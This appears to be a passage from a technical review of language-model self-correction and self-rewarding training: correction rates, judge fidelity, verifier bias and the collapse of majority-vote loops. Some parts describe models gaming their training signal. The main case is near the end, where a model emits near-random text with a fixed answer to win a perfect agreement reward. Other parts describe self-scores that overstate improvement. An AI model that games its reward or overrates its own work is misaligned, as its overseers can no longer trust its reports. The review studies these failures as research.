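The condition for improvement in a single round follows from arithmetic alone, so it applies in every case. The limit and the speed of approach also depend on the rates staying constant from round to round. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines both rates separately for each round, so they can change.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict the next several. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones over five rounds, on eight models and eight datasets. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant. When the researchers artificially set its initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same final value, as the formula requires. But their set-up favours constant rates, because in each round they repeated the question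 and gave the model only its latest answer.

Even if the rates for each question are constant, the average correction rate can fall, because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. In each round, it has a 60% chance of correcting each of 50 easy ones and no chance of correcting the other 50. It will correct about 30 in the first round, 12 of the remaining 70 in the second and 5 of the remaining 58 in the third. The correction rate drops from 30% to 17% and then 8%, although the model hasn't changed. The average introduction rate can fall for the same reason, because the most fragile right answers tend to become wrong first.

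*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) provides data that fit this explanation. Seven models wrote short Python programs, and after each failed test they received the error message and tried again, up to four times. On MBPP, a benchmark of basic problems, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 58% of its failures in the first round, 23% of the rest in the second, 4% in the third and 8% in the fourth. A constant repair rate of 58% would have raised the pass rate from 67.7% to about 99%, but the actual pass rate reached only 90.7%. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran and gave the wrong result.

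*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports a similar pattern for GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts, with the first producing 53% of the total gain. A model was 36 times as likely to repair a failing program if it had already solved the same task in another sample. Among the programs that were never repaired, the model reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of cases, and in about 49% when it could see the full history.

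Reitich found that rates also depend on the mix of problems. Rates averaged over five levels of arithmetic complexity predicted accuracy at a single level with an average error of 7 points, compared with 4 points for rates estimated separately for each level. Because revision changes the mix of remaining errors, a developer who measures the correction rate only once will probably expect too much from later rounds.

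If the rate at which a model corrects wrong answers and the rate at which it spoils right ones are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy can only rise or only fall from round to round. A rise followed by a fall means that a rate has changed, unless the pattern is noise. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks peaked after two rounds of correction and fell slightly after the third, but stayed above its first-round level. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped adding information about the right answer after the first pass. Repeated correction worked better for reducing social bias and toxic language, where *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance improved and then settled over five to ten rounds.

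### How self-bias can grow over rounds

Self-bias is a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested a related weakness by planting errors in the output of 14 models not specially trained in reasoning. On average, the models had a "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" sharply reduced the blind spot, which suggests that the models often knew how to correct the error but didn't look for it.

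Repeated refinement can increase self-bias even if the self-judge never changes. Suppose the model writes several independent drafts and keeps the one it scores highest, and that true quality and random judging error contribute equally to the differences in score. The judge is then likely to overrate the winning draft. The average overrating is 0.40 standard deviations of true quality with two drafts, 0.73 with four, and 1.01 with eight.

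True quality rises by the same amount in this example, so the answer improves, but the self-score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. A systematic bias is worse. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, each revision can add length and raise the score without improving the answer, which makes the self-score a poor guide to when the model should stop.

### Current models without outside feedback

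Self-correction works best when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a logic puzzle called SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them is simple. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

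The same kind of revision had very different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On its multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If these rates held over repeated revisions, its accuracy would level off at about 37%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the second attempt seems to have been closer to a new guess than to a correction.

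Stav and colleagues also found that, within a third benchmark, gains were larger on tasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

Many current models already revise their answers while they reason, before the user sees anything. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks these changes on Chinese picture puzzles by comparing the first answer a model favours with its final one. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. If 90% of its first answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 3 points. The benchmark study *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that extra rounds of self-correction add little for reasoning models, and this internal revision may be one reason.

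### Current models with outside feedback

If a test identifies the right answers, the model can leave them alone, so $i$ is zero. Accuracy then can't fall, and in the two-state model it approaches 100%. All seven models in Arimbur's study improved when given test results, by 16 to 30 points on MBPP. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 63.8% to 93.8%. But the same tests supplied the feedback and the final score, so a program with a fault the tests miss would still count as correct.

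Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good correction. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a word count or words to include. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best models have almost solved acting on exact feedback on these tasks. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

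Jiang and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to a requested change in length, a quantity similar to a controller's gain. Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word, so extra rounds gave the model no new starting point.

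Outside information can also be less reliable than the model's own answer. In Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems by itself, but only 67.4% after seeing worked solutions from a Mistral model that solved 34.6% alone. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones. When Llama supplied the solutions instead, Mistral corrected 263 answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, raising its accuracy to 85.2%.

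## How accurate a self-judge must be

When a model retrains on its own grades, a wrong grade can make its later answers and grades worse. No self-judge is right every time, so developers need to know how many grades can be wrong before retraining makes the model worse.

### Judge fidelity

For scores between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues define judge fidelity, the agreement between the self-judge and the oracle on the current model's answers, as

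$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

where $o$ is the oracle's score and $r_\theta$ is the self-judge's. If both only pass or fail an answer, $F$ is the share of answers on which they agree.

In the pass-or-fail case, three numbers determine fidelity. Let $q$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

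$$F = q\,h + (1-q)(1-f)$$

A judge that passes 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a fidelity of about 90% if the model is right 90% of the time, but only about 68% if the model is right half the time. Fidelity measured on answers from an earlier model or from people can therefore be far from fidelity on the current model's answers, even if the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rates.

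A judge can also have high fidelity even though its grades contain no information about which answers are right. One that passes every answer has a fidelity of $q$, so if the model is right 90% of the time, the judge agrees with the oracle on 90% of answers.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that avoids this problem. The generation-verification gap is the average oracle score of the model's answers after the self-judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score before. It measures how much the grades could improve the model if training copied the filtered answers perfectly. With pass-or-fail grades, and training only on answers that pass, the gap is

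$$\frac{q\,h}{q\,h + (1-q)\,f} - q \;=\; \frac{q\,(1-q)\,(h-f)}{q\,h + (1-q)\,f}$$

It is positive whenever the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones, however low its fidelity.

| Right answers, $q$ | Right answers passed, $h$ | Wrong answers passed, $f$ | Fidelity | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | 60% | 90% | +3.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 73% | −1.1 |
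| 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% | +20.0 |

A judge with 70% fidelity can thus be far more useful than one with 90%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. These models are old, so where the gaps appeared matters more than their sizes. On trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, although checking a finished grid is much simpler than solving the puzzle.

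The gap also tends to close as a loop continues. For a given judge, it was smaller when a more capable model wrote the answers, because that model's errors were harder to detect. When Song and colleagues retrained models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare but correct answers.

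A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't automatically get better at judging its solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to verify its own solutions, but training it to verify did improve its solutions. On several benchmarks, the improvement was about as large as that from ordinary training on solving.

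### Self-preference bias

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers from others. Song and colleagues found that when models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. This is only weak evidence of self-preference, because the models might have scored other models' answers just as highly.

In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidate answers come from the same model. If the judge gives each of them an extra point, their ranking doesn't change. The bonus does harm if it pushes most answers to the maximum score, because right and wrong answers then tie and the developer can't form preference pairs from them. It also lets more wrong answers through if the developer keeps every answer above a fixed score. An uneven bonus is more dangerous. If the judge gives higher scores to the model's usual phrasing,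 for example, each round will make that phrasing more common whether or not the answers are right.

### An experiment with flipped grades

Zhu and colleagues directly tested how accurate the judge in a self-rewarding loop must be. They ran three rounds on Llama-3.1-8B with safety questions, using GPT-5 as the oracle. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each question and judged whether each was safe. To count as safe, an answer had to refuse the request if it was harmful, or contain no dangerous information if the question was harmless.

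At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the answers safe and agreed with 84.8% of the model's grades. The researchers lowered this agreement rate, called fidelity, by flipping a random share of the grades that agreed with GPT-5. Flipping 10% of them, for example, cuts fidelity to 76.3%. They raised fidelity by correcting some of the grades that disagreed.

The model's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% when it trained on its own unaltered grades, and to as much as 95.6% with corrected grades. Flipping a small share of the good grades made quality decline instead, and at 17.0% fidelity it fell to 11.6%. But at that fidelity more than four in five grades are wrong, so the model is learning to prefer unsafe answers. The results at fidelities between about 72% and 81% are more relevant to real judges.

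The researchers also ran a control with a frozen judge. Both versions of the loop shared the same first update, including its flipped grades, and the researchers flipped no grades after that. In one version, the current model judged its own answers. In the other, a saved copy of the original model judged the answers while the generator kept training and writing new ones. The first update shows the immediate harm of bad grades, and the later difference between the two versions shows the amplification from letting the judge change with the generator. The first-round figures in the table are the total change minus the change in the later rounds.

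| Fidelity of the first grades | Total change in quality, live judge | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3, live judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the bad grades themselves lowered quality by only half a point, and almost all the damage came from feedback through the judge. Freezing the judge removed about 99% of the later decline at that level and 88% at 17.0%, which supports the prediction that a frozen judge prevents most amplification. The row for 76.3% also supports the prediction of late damage. Quality rose by about a point in the first round, so a developer who tested only one round would have concluded that the method worked.

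The frozen judge was the original model, whose grades were fairly accurate, so this control doesn't show that freezing a judge with lasting errors makes it harmless. Freezing also gives slightly worse results when the grades are good. Without any flips, the loop reached about 91.5% with the frozen judge and 92.2% with the live one, so feedback seems to amplify improvement as well.

The figures probably contain some noise too, since the live loop lost less in rounds 2 and 3 when the first grades had 67.8% fidelity (9.2 points) than when they had 72.1%.

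Zhu and colleagues trace the amplification to the shared weights. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss used to train the answers and $g_j$ the gradient of a loss that measures the judge's errors. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the answers changes the judge's loss by about

$$-\eta\, \langle g_a, g_j \rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training the answers also improves the judge. If bad grades turn $g_a$ far enough away from the other gradient, training the answers makes the judge worse and its next grades less reliable. The paper's defence limits how much answer training can change the judge. The proof covers one small step, and the paper leaves a theorem about many rounds to future work.

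### Why the threshold varies

Fidelity of about 80% was enough for Llama-3.1-8B on this task, but Zhu and colleagues stress that the threshold depends on the model and the task. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with 88.6% safe answers and a fidelity of 71.8%. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, with no flipped grades, reduced its safe answers to 45.4%. It improved only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong grades, raising its fidelity to about 80% or higher. The decline is better evidence of a practical risk than the results with flipped grades, because the model made these errors itself.

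Qwen3-4B, by contrast, had a fidelity of 78.5% on a set of reasoning questions, and its answer quality rose from 32.2% to 34.6%. The share of right answers may explain part of the difference. On the reasoning questions, a judge that failed every answer would have had a fidelity of 68%, so Qwen3-4B had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the safety questions, a judge that passed every answer would have had a fidelity of 89.9%, which is higher than Llama-3.1-8B's.

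For the same reason, rising fidelity doesn't prove that the judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After three ordinary rounds, Llama-3.1-8B had an answer quality of 92.2% and a fidelity of 91.1%, while the failing Llama-3.2-3B had 45.4% and 44.4%. A judge that passed almost everything would produce figures this close in both cases. Developers could check for this by separately measuring how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

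Zhu and colleagues also found in stress tests that changing only the training questions could cause an otherwise stable loop to decline. A developer who measures fidelity on one set of questions can't assume it will hold on another.

Measuring fidelity requires an oracle, but only for a sample of answers. In a run with a true fidelity of 91.1%, estimates from 32 checked answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With 256 answers, the standard deviation was 1.1 points. Independent random samples of pass-or-fail grades would vary more, by about 5.0 and 1.8 points, so a wider margin would be wise. A small sample can reveal a collapse but may not distinguish a slight gain from a clear loss, which differed by only about 4 points of fidelity in the flipping experiment. Estimating a fidelity near 78% to within 2 points takes about 1,600 checked answers.

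### Convergence to the verifier's own error

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated examples, and it need not be the model itself. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a linear regression model repeatedly retrains on examples that an imperfect outside verifier has accepted. The true coefficients are $\theta^*$, and the verifier's beliefs centre on $\theta_c$. It accepts an input $x$ with a generated label $y$ if

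$$|y - x^{T}\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes the verifier more selective and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise in the labels.

After one round of retraining, the model's expected squared error has three parts. The first is the random error from using a finite number of generated examples, which more examples can reduce. The second is what remains of the original model's random error after the verifier filters out examples that fit its assumptions poorly. The third is the bias the verifier adds. Retraining helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the new bias.

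Yi and colleagues prove that, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges over many rounds to $\theta_c$, wherever it started. If $\theta_c$ is wrong, the model ends up with the verifier's bias.

A single coefficient is enough to see this. Let its true value be 0, and let the original estimate have a random error with variance 1. Suppose that each round closes 20% of the distance to the verifier's centre $b$ and that there are enough examples to ignore sampling error. The expected squared error after $k$ rounds is then

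$$0.8^{2k} + b^2\,(1-0.8^k)^2$$

| Rounds | Verifier exactly right ($b=0$) | Small verifier error ($b=0.5$) | Large verifier error ($b=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The first round looks similar in all three columns, so early gains are weak evidence of the verifier's accuracy. When the verifier's error is small, stopping at round 7 is best, but even endless retraining leaves the model better than it started. When the verifier's error is large, the model improves for two rounds, then gets worse, and its own error eventually more than doubles from its original level.

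This theorem doesn't cover a self-judge, which changes along with the model. Suppose the verifier's centre is always the model's current estimate. The filter then removes labels equally on both sides of the model's predictions, so the next fit gives the same estimate on average. To improve the answers, a self-judge must be able to recognise mistakes that the generator still makes. The generation-verification gap measures this ability.

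Yi and colleagues also tested the theory on a network that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the distance between generated and real images fell to 21.2 on a standard measure. Training the network directly on all 60,000 images gave 17.6. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and the weakest could make the network worse. The strong verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the original network, so most of the improvement came from outside data that reached the network through the verifier's selections.

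### When stricter checking doesn't help

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, find that problems remain even when the verifier is unbiased. Their verifier has access to the exact answer and accepts any generated answer within a tolerance $\delta$ of it. The benefit of a smaller tolerance depends on how much the model's answers vary, so reducing it does not always help.

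Suppose a model estimates the final price of the jacket, which is \$75, and the verifier accepts estimates within \$5. The model's estimates average \$80. If their standard deviation is \$10, some fall below \$75, and the accepted estimates average about \$75.40. If it is only \$1, the verifier still accepts half of the estimates, but those average \$79.20, so training on them would barely change the model.

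In the first case, the tolerance $\delta$ is smaller than the spread of the estimates, and the remaining error in the average is proportional to the square of the ratio of tolerance to spread. The squared error that the model inherits from its original training is therefore multiplied by about $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to the sampling temperature of a language model. An intermediate level of noise works best, because too little leaves the verifier nothing useful to select, while too much adds random error by making the accepted sample small.

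Strict checking can also do harm when training updates only some of the parameters. The fixed parameters still contain errors, which affect both the answers and the choice of accepted examples. As the verifier becomes stricter, test error first falls, then rises because fewer examples remain to average out the effect of these errors. In an experiment on predicting human ratings of how similar two sentences are, an intermediate tolerance worked best whether training updated half the coefficients or all of them. The human ratings were noisy, which may also have made a very strict verifier perform worse.

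The two theories reach different conclusions about selectivity partly because they count examples differently. Yi and colleagues fix the number of examples left after filtering, so stricter filtering does not shrink the training set. Sheen and Zhou fix the number generated, so each rejection leaves less data to train on. Their assumption is closer to practice, where generating text costs money.

Sheen and Zhou prove that an exact verifier, if strict enough, shrinks the inherited error by a constant factor each round, down to a floor set by sampling error. With a loose tolerance, progress can be very slow, and doubling the ratio of tolerance to noise can quadruple the number of rounds needed. Unlike in the theory of Yi and colleagues, the model approaches the truth, but only because the verifier already has access to it.

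### Checking the questions as well as the answers

In the experiments so far, the questions came from outside the loop. In self-play, the model also writes the questions, and these can be faulty too. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of checking the questions from that of grading the answers.

One model, Qwen3-4B, served in two roles. As the proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input. As the solver, it predicted what the program would print. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. One version of the reward compared the solver's predictions with the program's real output. Another, discussed in the next section, rewarded agreement among the solver's own attempts.

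The researchers repeated the experiment with a tiny arithmetic language in which a valid program always has exactly one whole number as its output.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the arithmetic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | below 1% | 18–38% |

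In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Without the gate, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how Python displays numbers. Even a reward based on the real output is useless if that output changes from run to run.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without it. Their results support the second claim only for Python. In the arithmetic language, grading against the real output kept accuracy near its starting level without the gate, because questions in that language cannot be ambiguous.

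The gate also brings outside information into the loop, because it runs the programs instead of asking the model to judge them. It never checks the solver's answers, however. This suggests that a loop can tolerate weaker grading if something outside the model ensures that every question has a definite answer. Such a check is easy for programs but hard for questions about subjects like history or ethics.

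One of their findings looks less secure because it may not hold outside Python. With the gate off and agreement as the solver's reward, training in Python collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on a wrong answer. In the arithmetic language, however, the same proposer reward left the solver with 38% accuracy, compared with 18% without it.

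The researchers also let a fixed share of failed programs (the leak) through the gate, using agreement as the solver's reward. At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's self-score and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Between leaks of 20% and 40%, test accuracy fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. This collapse was not visible in an average over several kinds of test, which was still slightly above its starting level at a 40% leak. Comparing self-scores with an oracle on the training tasks would have given a much earlier warning.

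A perfectly strict gate still gave the best results, but learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data and the solver had used up the older ones. Loosening the gate did not help, because the shortage came mainly from a lack of new tasks at the right difficulty.

Loops seem to tolerate many more grading errors when neither the questions nor the judge depends on the model. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, with fixed questions, training on noisy grades becomes harmful only when the judge passes wrong answers more often than right ones. They also cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels preserved most of the benefit of an accurate one. The flipping experiment is consistent with this. Flipping 15% of Llama-3.1-8B's good grades in the first round lowered its score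 by about 0.6 points over three rounds with a frozen judge, but by 13.3 points when the judge changed with the model. An error rate that is safe with a fixed judge may therefore be far too high for a model that judges itself.

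## Why agreement with itself does not make a model right

Many loops reward an answer because the model gave it a high probability or produced it more often than any other. These rewards need neither an answer key nor a prompt asking the model to check its answers, and they work well as long as the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct. When those answers are wrong, retraining makes the model more confident in them.

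### How each round sharpens the model's preferences

Let the reward for an answer be its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. If the reference model is also the current one, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

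Each round raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$ the power is 2. If one answer starts 1.5 times as likely as the other, it is 2.25 times as likely after one round, 5.1 times after two and 25.6 times after three.

| Round | Accuracy if \$75 (right) starts at 60% | Accuracy if \$80 (wrong) starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
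| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% |

The update does not depend on which answer is right. A larger $\beta$ slows the process without changing its direction. With $\beta = 4$ the power is 1.25, the same as in the earlier example of a model that retrains on text sampled at temperature 0.8.

Majority voting has a similar effect. The model answers each question several times, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, just as in the earlier jacket example, where the self-judge always favoured one answer. The paper also proves that if the majority never changes, the model ends up always giving the initial majority answer, right or wrong. With few samples,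 the majority can change by chance. If a question has only two possible answers, one with a probability of 40% wins an outright majority of eight samples about 17% of the time.

The two rewards can still favour different answers, because log-probability depends on the whole text and a vote depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model reaches \$75 in eight different wordings, each with 10% probability, and \$80 in one wording with 20% probability. A vote favours \$75 by four to one. Under the log-probability reward with $\beta = 1$, the share of \$75 falls from 80% to 67%, then 33%, then 3% over three rounds of retraining, because the \$80 wording is the most likely single text. If \$75 is right, the model can therefore lose a correct answer that it originally gave most of the time.

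### What the convergence theorem proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses the log-probability loop when each round has only a finite number of samples. Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to question $x$. If that response always has a probability of 60%, $\kappa_t$ is 1.67, and it approaches 1 as the model becomes certain. It can be enormous for long responses. A model that gives its favourite token a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps has a condition number of about 38,000.

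The paper begins with a limit on what a single round can do. Let $n$ be the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose between. For any self-rewarding algorithm there is a hard case in which the new model still gives its own top response a probability of at most one half, on a share of questions that is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

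up to logarithmic factors. If the starting model is so diffuse that $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is comparable to $n$, one round can't reliably sharpen it. One half matters because below it, a model that picks the most likely token at every step may miss its own most likely response.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, the share of questions on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order

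$$\frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where}\quad S = \sqrt{1/c} \quad\text{and}\quad F_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{1-T}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two responses. Both must be positive. The theorem also assumes that training can represent the exact solution of each round and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof shows that the condition number contracts towards a fixed value, so the influence of a diffuse starting model, which enters through $\kappa_0$ in the term $F_T$, shrinks geometrically while $S$ stays the same.

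More rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and $F_T$ is never larger than $S$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and the largest possible $\kappa_0$, which is 100, the sum $S + F_T$ is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and never falls below 10. For the same reason, the paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to suppress the start, $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$, never gives a positive number. The condition on $\beta$ is also extreme. With 10,000 samples it implies a $\beta$ of about 0.01, and the exact update then raises probabilities to roughly the 101st power, which turns a 60 to 40 split into near-certainty in one round.

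More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that the model settles on correct answers. Its definitions and assumptions never refer to a correct answer. "Failure" means that the model isn't sure enough of its own top response, and the proof compares each new model with one that always gives the previous model's top response. In the jacket table, the condition number falls from 1.67 to 1.04 whether \$75 or \$80 starts out more probable, and both runs count as successes under the theorem. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim to fit an outside preference, but it also describes the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that description, because a biased model that becomes certain of its answers also counts as a success. The proof shows that the loop settles, which is the second of the three meanings of "stable". It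 also covers only the log-probability reward, so it can't explain the gains of Llama 2 70B, which graded its answers with a written rubric.

### When the most common answer is usually right

The mathematics doesn't settle whether these rewards go with good performance, so the case for them rests on evidence about models. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the responses it rewards most. The paper accepts that no one can know in advance whether such rewards go with good performance, but argues from the success of earlier self-training methods that they often do. On this view, a model has hidden knowledge because it would score its best responses highest but doesn't reliably produce them.

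Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose the right answer is the model's most likely answer on 80% of questions, where it has a probability of 60%. On the other 20%, a wrong answer is the most likely, and the right one has a probability of 30%. The model starts with an accuracy of 54%, and complete sharpening raises it to 80%. If the right answer is the most likely on only 30% of questions, with the same probabilities, sharpening lowers accuracy from 39% to 30%. Sharpening can't raise accuracy above the share of questions on which the right answer is already the most likely, so at best it makes one attempt as accurate as a vote over many.

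He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes, rewarding it for confident answers. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of its initial answer. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The early gains of these methods therefore come mostly from giving a good answer more consistently.

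### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for much longer than the two or three rounds of earlier experiments. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and learned from the votes. In separate runs, they trained it on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 older problems from the American competition AIME, and 17,398 harder problems from the DAPO collection, then tested it on other competitions.

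On all three training sets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With MATH and AIME, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final accuracy, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

The model's own reward and its distance from the original model both jumped just as its accuracy fell. After the collapse, it answered nearly every question with an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This earns a perfect score because answers that never vary always agree with the majority. The control argument predicts this late damage.

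Sharpening alone doesn't explain a large fall in accuracy. If the majority answer to each question never changed, accuracy would level off at that of the initial vote. For it to fall much further, majority answers have to change from right to wrong, and the theorem of He and colleagues assumes they don't. They can change because the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one changes its answers to others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) measured this directly and found that the share of majority answers that were correct fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong majority labels and kept the right ones, training stayed stable. Removing them requires the answer key, so this experiment identifies the cause but doesn't provide a remedy.

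Shafayat and colleagues ran a control much like a frozen judge, in which the original model voted once on every problem and those labels stayed fixed throughout training. Training was much more stable than with live votes and reached about the same accuracy. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong, so wrong labels do far more harm when later votes can add to them. Collapse also took longer on easy problems. On the third of DAPO that was easiest for the original model, training did not collapse in three passes, and accuracy approached that of training with true answers on the full set. The researchers could select these problems without an answer key by measuring how strongly the model's answers agreed.

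A self-training loop on a small set of questions may not collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Once all the model's answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question. With a small set, the model soon reaches this point on every question. A large set keeps supplying new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easiest way to raise the reward.

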